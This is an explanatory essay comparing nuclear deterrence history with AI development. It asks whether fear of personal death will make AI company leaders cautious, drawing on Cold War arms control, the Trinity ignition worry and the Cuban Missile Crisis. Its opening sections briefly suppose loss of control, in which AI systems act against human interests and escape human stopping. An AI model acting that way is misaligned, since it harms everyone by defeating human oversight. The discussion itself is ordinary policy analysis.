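# Nuclear Deterrence and Self-Interested Restraint: What Leaders' Exposure to Catastrophe Shows About AI Development

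## The argument from nuclear restraint to self-interested caution about AI

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. For most of the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders could have started a nuclear war at short notice, but none did. Such a war would probably have killed them and a large part of their populations. Some people infer that the developers of artificial intelligence (AI) will also be careful, because an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too, and they want to live as much as those leaders did.

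The argument concerns the leaders of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with human-level mental abilities, and eventually superintelligence (ASI), which would surpass people. The argument from self-interest looks strongest for loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and nobody can stop them, because an uncontrolled superintelligence might leave no survivors. Misuse, in which a person uses a working system to harm others, for example to help make a biological weapon, is a different danger that the developer may well survive.

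This danger was widely reported in September 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces the episode largely to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Hubinger works on safety, but at a company that builds AI, so a person can evidently put the odds that high and stay. If fear makes such people careful, it must affect how they build AI more than whether they build it.

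### How common the nuclear comparison is

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history, strategy or regulation. They address four problems: how societies first try to control a transformative technology, how rival states handle the security risks, what international institutions might do, and how a government should regulate safety at home. The works often justify the comparison by pointing to the scale of the possible harm and to both technologies' peaceful and dangerous uses. They also repeatedly note that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, that private companies lead AI development whereas governments led nuclear development, and that AI has produced no shared alarm like the one that followed Hiroshima.

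Hatz defends the comparison against critics who find the two technologies too different. A failed nuclear policy can serve as a warning, and a bold one, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, can widen the range of ideas that people are willing to discuss. Neither use requires AI to resemble a bomb closely. This defence does not extend to the argument from self-interest, which is a prediction about how people will behave and fails if AI developers lack whatever made nuclear-armed leaders careful. The four problems in the review also do not include the personal fear of decision-makers. The closest topic it covers is deterrence between states, including a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that rival powers could deter each other from seizing dominance through superintelligence, because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure.

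American officials have drawn a different lesson from the same history, focusing on the race to build the bomb rather than the decades in which nobody used it. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The following year, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites both as signs that the nuclear analogy has prevailed over many others.

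### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

The simplest statement of the argument is in *People will try to make ASI*, an undated dialogue written by an opponent of it. A character named Bob expects AI to show frightening abilities before it could take over, and small catastrophes to come before large ones. He concludes, "No one wants to die so we'll coordinate at this point." Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar argument in May 2023, just after announcing his departure from Google. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports that the one hope Hinton offered was that people are "all in the same boat" and so ought to be able to cooperate on preventing an AI takeover.

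Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told reporters in 2023 that AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Fortune, 2023). His argument does not rely on cooperation. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, expects governments to act out of self-interest. In Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, he says Beijing will not let a Chinese company build AGI and lose control of it, because Chinese leaders "like their power", and that Washington will reason the same way. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes a milder argument in *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*, where it sees "a real case" that people can handle AI as they have so far handled nuclear weapons on high alert.

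LeCun's version of the argument applies to each builder separately, so it works only if every capable builder sees the danger. Hinton's requires rivals to reach an agreement. Tegmark's requires governments to overrule companies, and it would hold even if the companies' own caution had no effect.

In the same talk, Hinton also said that stopping might be rational but that competition between companies and between countries made it unlikely. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race" that both sides lose if either one finishes. According to a Lowy Institute article, the prize for finishing first is so large that each side will launch an unsafe system rather than wait.

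In the dialogue, Bob's opponent Alice raises several objections. She argues that companies have strong business reasons to believe their systems are safe, and that people will treat each sign of danger as a reason to hurry, so that the right side gets there first. She adds that people understand bombs but are unfamiliar with the threat from a machine smarter than they are. She also disputes that the nuclear record is good, citing the false alarm in which a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to judge whether American missiles were on their way.

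Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, give the longest reply. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, answers the objection "If everyone dies, they die too" partly by pointing to incentives. An engineer at OpenAI may believe that Google would destroy the world anyway, and that resigning would therefore mean giving up a very large salary without saving anyone. In 2025, Elon Musk gave a similar reason for entering the race, saying that it was happening with or without him and that he would "rather be a participant".

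Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on psychology. Inventors have often trusted things that hurt them. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. AI executives have grown used to odds of disaster that would horrify a bridge engineer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect, but do not claim to know, that many people who quote such figures do not really picture their own deaths. Their examples of inventors are selective, since nobody collects stories of the engineers who got scared and stopped. Valier's case proves that the wish to live can fail to protect someone, but not that it usually fails.

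Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, doubts that nuclear theory fits AI at all, because a misaligned AI system has no cities or population to threaten. This is a serious problem for plans to deter AI systems, but not for the argument from self-interest, which depends on the human developer being afraid.

### The premises

Taken apart, the argument has five premises:

1. A nuclear war would have killed or ruined the leaders who could start one.
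2. The leaders knew this.
3. The knowledge changed their decisions, so that they gave up steps they would otherwise have taken.
4. Their decisions controlled the outcome, so that peace came from what they chose and not from luck or from other people's choices.
5. AI developers stand in the same position.

The following sections test these in turn. The first four concern history, and any of them can fail while the others hold. A leader with a deep enough bunker might expect to survive. Another might face death but seldom think about it, or think about it daily and still do what an alliance seemed to require. Even if every leader was frightened and careful, a faulty radar or a panicking officer could have started a war anyway, in which case chance is part of the reason there wasn't one. We can't tell how large a part from the absence of nuclear war alone, because a run of luck would have left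 the same record.

The fifth premise repeats the first four with AI developers in place of presidents, but it also shifts from using a dangerous technology to building one. American and Soviet leaders showed restraint in using nuclear weapons but very little in building them, and by the mid-1980s the two countries together held more than 60,000 warheads. A government can build thousands of warheads and keep them for decades without firing one. When the danger is losing control of an AI system, the dangerous act may be training the system or switching it on, and nobody has to order the catastrophe. The nuclear decisions that most resemble an AI company's decisions may therefore be the ones about building weapons, where shared danger restrained leaders least.

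The rewards differ too. A Cold War leader had little to gain from launching a nuclear attack. The makers of a successful AI system stand to gain money and fame, and perhaps cures for diseases that would otherwise kill them. Self-interest therefore gives AI developers reasons both to be cautious and to press ahead.

### What a leader may fear for

A leader may fear for their own life and family, their hold on office, their country, or humanity as a whole. Only the first two fears are self-interested in a narrow sense, because the loss would fall on the leader or on a small circle whose fate most people hardly separate from their own. A leader who fears for the country or for humanity is afraid for other people, and would still be afraid if guaranteed a safe refuge.

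The historical record seldom shows which of the four fears moved a leader, because a large nuclear war threatened to realize all of them at once. A decision to step back in a crisis is therefore consistent with any of them. Leaders' own words are of limited help, since politicians speak of the nation and of mankind whatever their private motives, and few would want to admit in a memoir that they had feared for their own lives. The useful evidence comes from cases in which a choice protects against some of these dangers but not others, such as a shelter that would save the president but not the capital, or a concession that would save the country but end the leader's career.

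Leaders' fear of losing office is an especially unreliable source of caution. Tegmark expects it to make governments stop companies from building AGI, but the same fear discourages nuclear disarmament. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that leaders of nuclear-armed states feel they "would be destroyed politically" if they pursued disarmament unilaterally. The head of an AI company depends on a board and investors to keep the job, and they may punish delay more readily than risk-taking.

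How well the argument applies to AI depends on why Cold War leaders held back. If they did so mainly because they felt responsible for a country, the argument does not easily extend to company executives, who have no such responsibility. It extends better if the leaders mainly feared for their own lives, since executives could also die in a catastrophe.

### Nuclear weapons and who can launch them

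The first atomic bombs were fission weapons, which split the nuclei of heavy atoms, uranium or plutonium, in a chain reaction that releases a huge amount of energy in an instant. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. Fusion weapons, or hydrogen bombs, use a fission explosion to squeeze and heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei join. The first full-scale hydrogen device the United States tested, in 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

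The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. During those four years, Harry Truman could have used the bomb again without fear of nuclear retaliation, so the risk of being killed in a Soviet nuclear attack does not explain why he didn't.

American leaders faced greater personal danger as nuclear weapons became faster to deliver. Bombers took hours to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union. Long-range missiles, which both sides had by the end of the 1950s, took about half an hour and, unlike bombers, could not be recalled. Submarines could fire from closer in, which cut the flight time to perhaps a quarter of an hour or less. In that time a government had to detect the launch, judge whether the warning was real and reach the leader, who then had a few minutes at most to decide.

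In the United States, only the president can order a launch, and an aide carrying the necessary equipment follows wherever the president goes. Gibbons notes that some other nuclear-armed states require more than one person to agree. Leaders can also give commanders launch authority in advance, so that an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the leader. *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (Bracken, 2019) counts nine nuclear-armed states and treats this delegation as one of the main processes in the global system of nuclear command. Delegation weakens the fourth premise wherever it exists, because a leader's fears do not determine what a submarine captain does.

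Gibbons likens the president's sole authority to the position of people such as Amodei or OpenAI's Sam Altman, who individually decide whether to release a model that could eventually harm millions. In both cases very few people decide, but a launch order kills within the hour, whereas the harm Gibbons has in mind would come later, through the many people who use the model.

### Deterrence and second-strike capability

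Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that would outweigh anything gained by the act. Nuclear deterrence works only if a country can still carry out its threat after being attacked. If one country could destroy all of another's weapons in a surprise strike, its leaders would be tempted to try in a crisis, and the other country's leaders, knowing this, would be tempted to fire first. Second-strike capability, which means having forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate, removes much of this temptation. Missile submarines serve this purpose well because they are hard to find.

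When both sides have such forces, each can destroy the other no matter who fires first. Strategists call this condition, and the doctrine of accepting it, mutually assured destruction (MAD). Gunitsky writes that every country has in effect made itself a hostage to guarantee its own good behaviour. Because the hostage is the country, the threat can work even on a leader who expects to sit out the war in a bunker, provided that the leader cares about what retaliation would destroy.

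## What the threat of retaliation restrained and what it did not

The threat of retaliation restrains an attacker less when a surprise attack is more likely to disarm the victim. A short calculation shows how likely that must be before an attack makes sense to a leader who weighs only gains and losses.

### When striking first pays

Let *p* be the chance that a first strike destroys all the enemy's nuclear forces, so that no retaliation follows. Call the gain from such a success *V* and the loss from retaliation *D*, and set the value of continued peace at zero. A strike brings *V* with probability *p* and costs *D* with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected value is *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D*. That beats peace only if

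*p* > *D* / (*V* + *D*).

With illustrative values of *V* = 10 and *D* = 100, the strike is worthwhile only if the chance of complete success exceeds 0.91. If *D* is 1,000, the chance has to exceed 0.99.

Odds like that are very hard to reach, because the attack has to work against every weapon. Suppose the enemy has 100 missile silos and each attacking warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. Two warheads aimed at the same silo have a 96 percent chance of destroying it, but the chance of destroying all 100 silos this way is only about 2 percent. Submarines make the attacker's task harder. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Luisa Rodriguez in a November 2025 interview that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

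So far the leader's alternative to striking has been peace. But the enemy may attack a leader who waits. Let *q* be the chance of that and *L* the loss if it happens. Waiting is now worth −*qL* instead of zero, and the condition becomes

*p* > (*D* − *qL*) / (*V* + *D*).

*L* should be a little larger than *D*, because an enemy can do more damage by striking first than by retaliating with the weapons it has left. The table shows how this changes the threshold, again using invented numbers, with *V* = 10 throughout.

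| Loss from retaliation (*D*) | Chance the enemy strikes first (*q*) | Loss if it does (*L*) | Striking pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | – | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0 | – | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 110 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1,010 | 0.79 |

If leaders see a one-in-five chance of being attacked (*q* = 0.2), the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.71. Shared danger can therefore push leaders towards war as well as away from it. Making the war ten times worse adds little restraint, because it also makes waiting ten times worse. As the losses grow, the threshold approaches 1 − *q*, here 0.8, rather than 1.

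Each side's *q* also depends on how tempted the other side is to strike first, a spiral that the economist Thomas Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Second-strike forces weaken this spiral by pushing *p* close to zero. A strike with no hope of disarming the enemy is worthwhile only if *qL* exceeds *D*. In the third row of the table, that requires leaders to be more than 90 percent sure that an attack is coming, and they rarely are without a convincing false alarm.

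The formula poorly explains American restraint during the years of the US nuclear monopoly, when *D* was small by later standards, although the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Winter-Levy argues that American leaders held back because they thought the public would not tolerate a surprise attack and because they did not want to be the aggressors in a new war.

### Assured destruction and the ABM Treaty

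In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), published when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that armed forces had existed until then to win wars and must now exist mainly to avert them. The first requirement was to ensure that a country could retaliate if attacked. In the late 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, pointed out that countries could not take this ability for granted, since an enemy could destroy bombers on a few known airfields before they took off. Basing missiles in submarines and hardened silos solved this problem.

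Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, set a numerical standard for retaliation, which he called assured destruction. By his later estimates, American forces had to be able to absorb a Soviet attack and then destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. About 400 one-megaton explosions would do this, and beyond that point each extra weapon would destroy little more. In budget disputes, the standard gave McNamara a reason to refuse the air force's requests for more missiles.

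Most targets in the American war plan were still military. General George Lee Butler went through the plan target by target when he took charge of American strategic forces near the end of the Cold War. In a 1999 speech reproduced in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, he said it listed 12,500 targets for some 10,000 nuclear weapons.

Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute added "mutual" to McNamara's phrase "assured destruction" so that the initials would spell MAD, which was his opinion of the policy. He wanted the United States to build missile defences, and thought it perverse for a government to leave its own citizens exposed on purpose.

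McNamara's side replied that a defence could make war more likely. A shield that couldn't stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. Building one would raise *p*, and the Soviet Union would have to add missiles to lower it again. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 followed this logic. It allowed each country two sites, later cut to one, with 100 interceptors per site. That was far too few to stop a large attack, so both governments had in effect agreed to stay vulnerable.

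Ronald Reagan began a large research programme on missile defence in 1983, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. The companion agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries added warheads.

### Whether the superpowers accepted vulnerability

In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, gave the fullest account of how mutual vulnerability should affect politics. He argued that once both sides have second-strike capability, neither can meaningfully win a war. Leaders should then avoid war with each other, crises should be rare, and the exact balance of forces should matter little, since a country that can already destroy its enemy gains nothing from another thousand warheads.

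Leaders avoided war but kept competing. Throughout the Cold War both superpowers invested in counterforce, the ability to attack an opponent's weapons and command system to limit or prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union built heavy missiles that threatened American silos and put an interceptor system around Moscow. The United States made its missiles more accurate and tracked Soviet submarines, which were supposed to be safe from attack, with networks of underwater microphones.

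Brendan Rittenhouse Green, in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), finds that American officials in the 1970s doubted that the nuclear stalemate was stable and tried to gain an edge. He argues that they even used arms control to compete, steering the rivalry away from numbers of weapons and towards technology, where the United States was stronger. Green's earlier work with Austin Long suggests that Soviet leaders noticed this and were not confident that they could always retaliate.

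Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that such doubts were reasonable, because a secure arsenal is hard to build and can become insecure again. In 2017 they estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 percent chance three decades later. If technology can change *p* that much, a leader has good reason to keep developing it, whether to attack or to defend against an attack.

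Defenders of the nuclear revolution have a good answer on whether nuclear weapons would be used. They argue that the search for counterforce never came close to making an attack attractive. An 80 percent chance of destroying one silo is far below a 99 percent chance of destroying a whole arsenal, and no government can rehearse the attack on its real target. Nikita Lalwani, also of the Carnegie Endowment, asked Rodriguez's listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to believe it and then risk the country's survival on it. The defending side can also add decoys, jam sensors or drive its mobile launchers faster.

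Jervis also had an explanation for the building of weapons: the policy was irrational. He had criticised American strategy as irrational since the early 1980s and attributed much of it to leaders who had not accepted what the weapons meant. Butler came to a similar view, and blamed "fear, and ignorance and greed, and ego and power, and turf and dollars" as much as theories of deterrence.

This defends Jervis's advice better than it defends his predictions. If officials who understood the danger as well as anyone kept building weapons for forty years out of confusion, rivalry and budget politics, then shared danger was too weak to override these influences. The two camps disagree about whether the officials were rational, but they agree on what the officials did, which matters more here.

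American planners still work to a requirement called damage limitation, the ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces on the ground, intercept them in flight or otherwise disable them. The Arms Control Association, in *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), calls such requirements a key driver of past arms races and reports that the Pentagon plans to give them less weight. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August 2026 that since both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, neither can "absolutely dominate". The Pentagon's review would also put more emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes, so accepting vulnerability to a full-scale nuclear attack may come with a greater willingness to threaten limited nuclear use.

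### Restraint in building

Governments had chances to stop before the arsenals existed. The Baruch Plan, which the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, would have let a new atomic authority inspect every country and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and forgo a weapon that its rival still had. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, which would have disarmed the United States with no assurance that anyone else was keeping the bargain. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that summer, during the negotiations. A United Nations commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

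After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, American officials had to decide whether to rush the development of a hydrogen bomb. The government's scientific advisers on atomic energy, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme, and most of them warned that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide. Truman made the decision in January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. By the usual account, he asked whether the Russians could build one, was told they could, and said there was no choice.

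He may have been right about the Russians, since Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness. But if so, the shared danger gave neither government a reason to stop, because each expected the other to continue.

By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the total at 12,187 in January 2026, a fall of more than four fifths. Fear of war deserves some of the credit for this restraint, since Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles in 1987. Most of the reduction, however, came after the Cold War ended. The warheads were no less destructive in 1992 than in 1982, but the relationship between the governments that owned them had changed.

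The total number of warheads also gives too favorable a picture now, because it is still falling only as the United States and Russia dismantle warheads they retired earlier. Stockpiles available for use grew by about 130 warheads in the year to January 2026, to 9,745, and between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on missiles at high alert. All nine nuclear-armed states were strengthening their arsenals.

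### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Washington Examiner, *Farewell to arms control*, 2026). In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had proposed that both sides keep to the limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally answered, according to Liang (*New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). Russia then said it would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did.

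Missile defence was again in dispute. When he made his offer, Putin warned that American plans to put interceptors in space could "nullify" efforts to preserve the status quo. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which quotes the warning, thought an extension would carry its own dangers, including a greater risk of a Chinese war against Taiwan.

Russia and the United States could both expand their deployed arsenals quickly by putting stored warheads on existing missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent this way. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calculates that American land-based missiles could carry 800 warheads instead of 400, and submarines another 800 to 900, though full loading would cost money and limit how the submarines operate. In *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*,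 Knox (2026) expected that deployed forces could double within a few years.

Nothing on that scale had happened by late 2026. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within days of the expiry that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. In November, Lewis's *The 700 Club* (2026) still counted fewer than 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each of the three largest nuclear powers: 659 for the United States, 540 for Russia and about 492 for China. The American and Russian figures date from September 2022, when the two governments last exchanged them, so they would not include anything the navy has added since.

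Lewis proposes that the United States, Russia and China simply promise to stay under 700, which is attractive because none of them would have to dismantle anything. Lewis worries most about China, which has more than 600 warheads and is on course for over 1,000 by 2030. Lewis also worries that this growth puts pressure on the United States, and then Russia, to build more, because planned increases are hard to cancel.

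A leader can evidently believe that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war, and that nearly all of his own nuclear weapons are unnecessary, and still keep them. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated the statement Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no limits or timetable, and *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026) noted that they announced no arms control talks. That morning Trump had told Fox News that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, but that deep cuts were hard for him to make, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The American stockpile is about 3,700 weapons.

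### The test that might have burned the atmosphere

In all these decisions, the danger to the builders came from how someone might later use the weapons, but in one case they feared the test itself. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might start fusion reactions in the air, which is mostly nitrogen. If nitrogen nuclei fused fast enough, each region of hot air would ignite the next, and the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone, including the physicists.

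Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the project. Hans Bethe, who would head the theoretical division at Los Alamos, checked Teller's calculations and found unjustified assumptions. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes Bethe saying in 1982, "I didn't believe it from the first minute." Teller then worked on the problem with Emil Konopinski, and they set out the argument with Cloyd Marvin in an August 1946 report, a year after the first test.

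The fire can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it. The main loss comes from electrons, which radiate strongly at high temperatures. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes without heating the next layer. The physicists assumed the worst where they lacked measurements, for example that nitrogen nuclei react almost whenever they collide hard enough. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered.

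The ratio of energy losses to gains, called the safety factor, shrank as the temperature rose, a trend the report described as disquieting. It fell to about 1.6, according to the summary reproduced in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* That figure applied at more than 100 billion degrees and already included the pessimistic assumptions. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a further finding that only a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres could produce such heat, and that even then another form of energy loss, Compton scattering, would stop the reaction.

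Bethe gave a simpler argument in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020. The material around an exploding bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, so nuclear reactions must be rarer in that material than in stars, which burn slowly.

It is less clear what risk the project would have accepted. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this story because the physicists had concluded that ignition was impossible and had never calculated odds. The story also does not fit well with Compton's memoir, published three years before the interview, in which he recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance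 of ending mankind. The three-in-a-million figure may be only Buck's version of a conversation about very small risks.

The Manhattan Project's scientists went ahead with the test because they thought there was no danger of igniting the atmosphere, not because they had decided to accept a small risk. Fear that Germany would get the bomb first had driven the project for most of its life, but Germany surrendered two months before the test in July 1945. By then the scientists were joking about the danger, and Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the explosion would destroy the world or only New Mexico. When the flash lasted longer than James Conant, one of the project's leaders, had expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

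This is the best nuclear evidence that people who might die from their own technology will stop and check it. It helped that a handful of physicists could do the check with pencil and paper, using forces they understood well. But the people who cleared the test were also building the bomb, and they worked in secret. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he had found no sign that they raised the matter with civilian leaders. The 1946 report ended by calling for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

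Wanting to survive gives people a reason to check their calculations, but it does not make the calculations correct. In 1954, weapon designers from Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield about 6 megatons. They had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion, and the actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

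## Kennedy's and Khrushchev's fear in the Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came closer to nuclear war than at any other time, and within two weeks both governments made concessions. Historians know much of what the leaders said in private because President John F. Kennedy secretly recorded his meetings and the official Vladimir Malin took notes at meetings of the Soviet leadership. If being in danger themselves made the leaders careful, these records should contain some sign of it.

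Fidel Castro came to power in Cuba in 1959. In April 1961, Cuban exiles backed by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, where Castro's forces defeated them within days. In May 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, persuaded his colleagues to station nuclear missiles on the island in secret. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, concludes that Khrushchev mainly wanted to deter another invasion and to make up for having only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil.

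| Date (1962) | Events |
|---|---|
| 14–16 October | An American U-2 spy plane photographs missile sites in Cuba, and Kennedy hears of them on the 16th. |
| 22 October | Kennedy announces a naval blockade, which he calls a quarantine, and demands that the missiles go. |
| 22–25 October | Soviet leaders order ships carrying weapons to turn back and discuss dismantling the missiles. |
| 26 October | Khrushchev offers to withdraw if the United States promises not to invade Cuba. |
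| 27 October | Khrushchev adds a demand that American missiles leave Turkey. A Soviet crew shoots down a U-2 over Cuba, killing the pilot. Kennedy accepts the first offer in public and promises in secret to remove the missiles from Turkey. |
| 28 October | Khrushchev announces that the missiles will leave Cuba. |

### Khrushchev's retreat

On the night of Kennedy's speech, Khrushchev met the Presidium, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party. According to Malin's notes, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Presidium Protocol No. 59* (1962), he told the meeting that he had wanted to intimidate the United States, not start a war. "The tragic thing — they can attack, and we will respond," he said, and this could grow into a large-scale war. Such a war would have threatened him, his country and much of the world, and he did not single out any of these dangers.

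Khrushchev was frightened enough to order home the ships that had not yet reached Cuba. But at the same meeting he considered letting Soviet troops there use tactical (short-range battlefield) nuclear weapons against an American landing. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, advised waiting, to avoid giving the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons themselves.

Khrushchev's letters are a poor guide to his mood. In his *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 24, 1962*, he demanded, "By what right did you do this?" This was a day or so after the order to turn the ships around. On October 25, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), he told his colleagues to send back another ship with "special cargo" and proposed dismantling the missile sites in exchange for an American promise to leave Cuba alone. His colleagues called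 this a reasonable tactic that would strengthen Cuba. There is no mention of anyone's death in the notes, but they are so terse that this proves little.

Khrushchev proposed withdrawing the missiles before either of the two frights that writers often credit with changing his mind. His son Sergei, in American Heritage's *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved The World* (2002), writes that Khrushchev realised the missiles had to go when he learned that his own forces had shot down a U-2, and that a message from Castro then removed any remaining doubt. The U-2 was lost two days after Khrushchev's proposal, so these frights can explain why he settled so quickly on the 28th, but not why he had begun to look for a way out.

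Khrushchev wrote most openly about fear on 26 October. In the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), he told Kennedy that only "lunatics or suicides" would attack the United States, since it would reply in kind. "We, however, want to live," he wrote. He wrote that he had been through two wars and knew that war ends only "when it has rolled through cities and villages". He compared the crisis to a knotted rope that would tighten as the two leaders pulled, until neither could untie it.

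Khrushchev's fear in this letter was partly for his own life, but he put other people's lives first. He wrote that Communists valued their own lives and valued the lives of the peoples even more, and that he was responsible for the Soviet people as Kennedy was for the American people. He was also bargaining. The line about wanting to live is part of an argument that the missiles threatened nobody, and a few lines earlier he had assured Kennedy that all the weapons in Cuba were defensive. He may have been sincere, but he would have had reason to write the same words even if he had been calm.

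There is some evidence that Khrushchev's demands changed as his fear did. According to his son Sergei, the draft of the 26 October letter also asked for the removal of American missiles from Turkey and Italy. Khrushchev struck out that request after receiving an intelligence report that the United States would invade Cuba within two days. The next morning he read that the invasion was off, and regretted his haste.

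Malin's notes for the 27th fit this account. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), Khrushchev asks whether the Americans could attack now and answers, "I think they will not bring themselves to do it." If the Soviet Union could also get American bases out of Turkey and Pakistan, he said, "we will end up victorious". His new letter left out Pakistan but still included Turkey. So when an attack seemed less likely, he demanded more. Sergei, however, was writing forty years later and defending his father. Morgan gives another reason for the new demand: Khrushchev had just read a column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann that suggested the trade. Both could be true, since the column would have shown Khrushchev what to ask for and the calmer news would have encouraged him to ask.

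In the *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, Khrushchev wrote more about duty than about death. He agreed that a president's first concern was the security of the United States and wrote, "I bear these same obligations". He pointed out that Soviet sentries on the Turkish border could see their Turkish counterparts, so his country had as much reason to object to nearby missiles as Kennedy's did.

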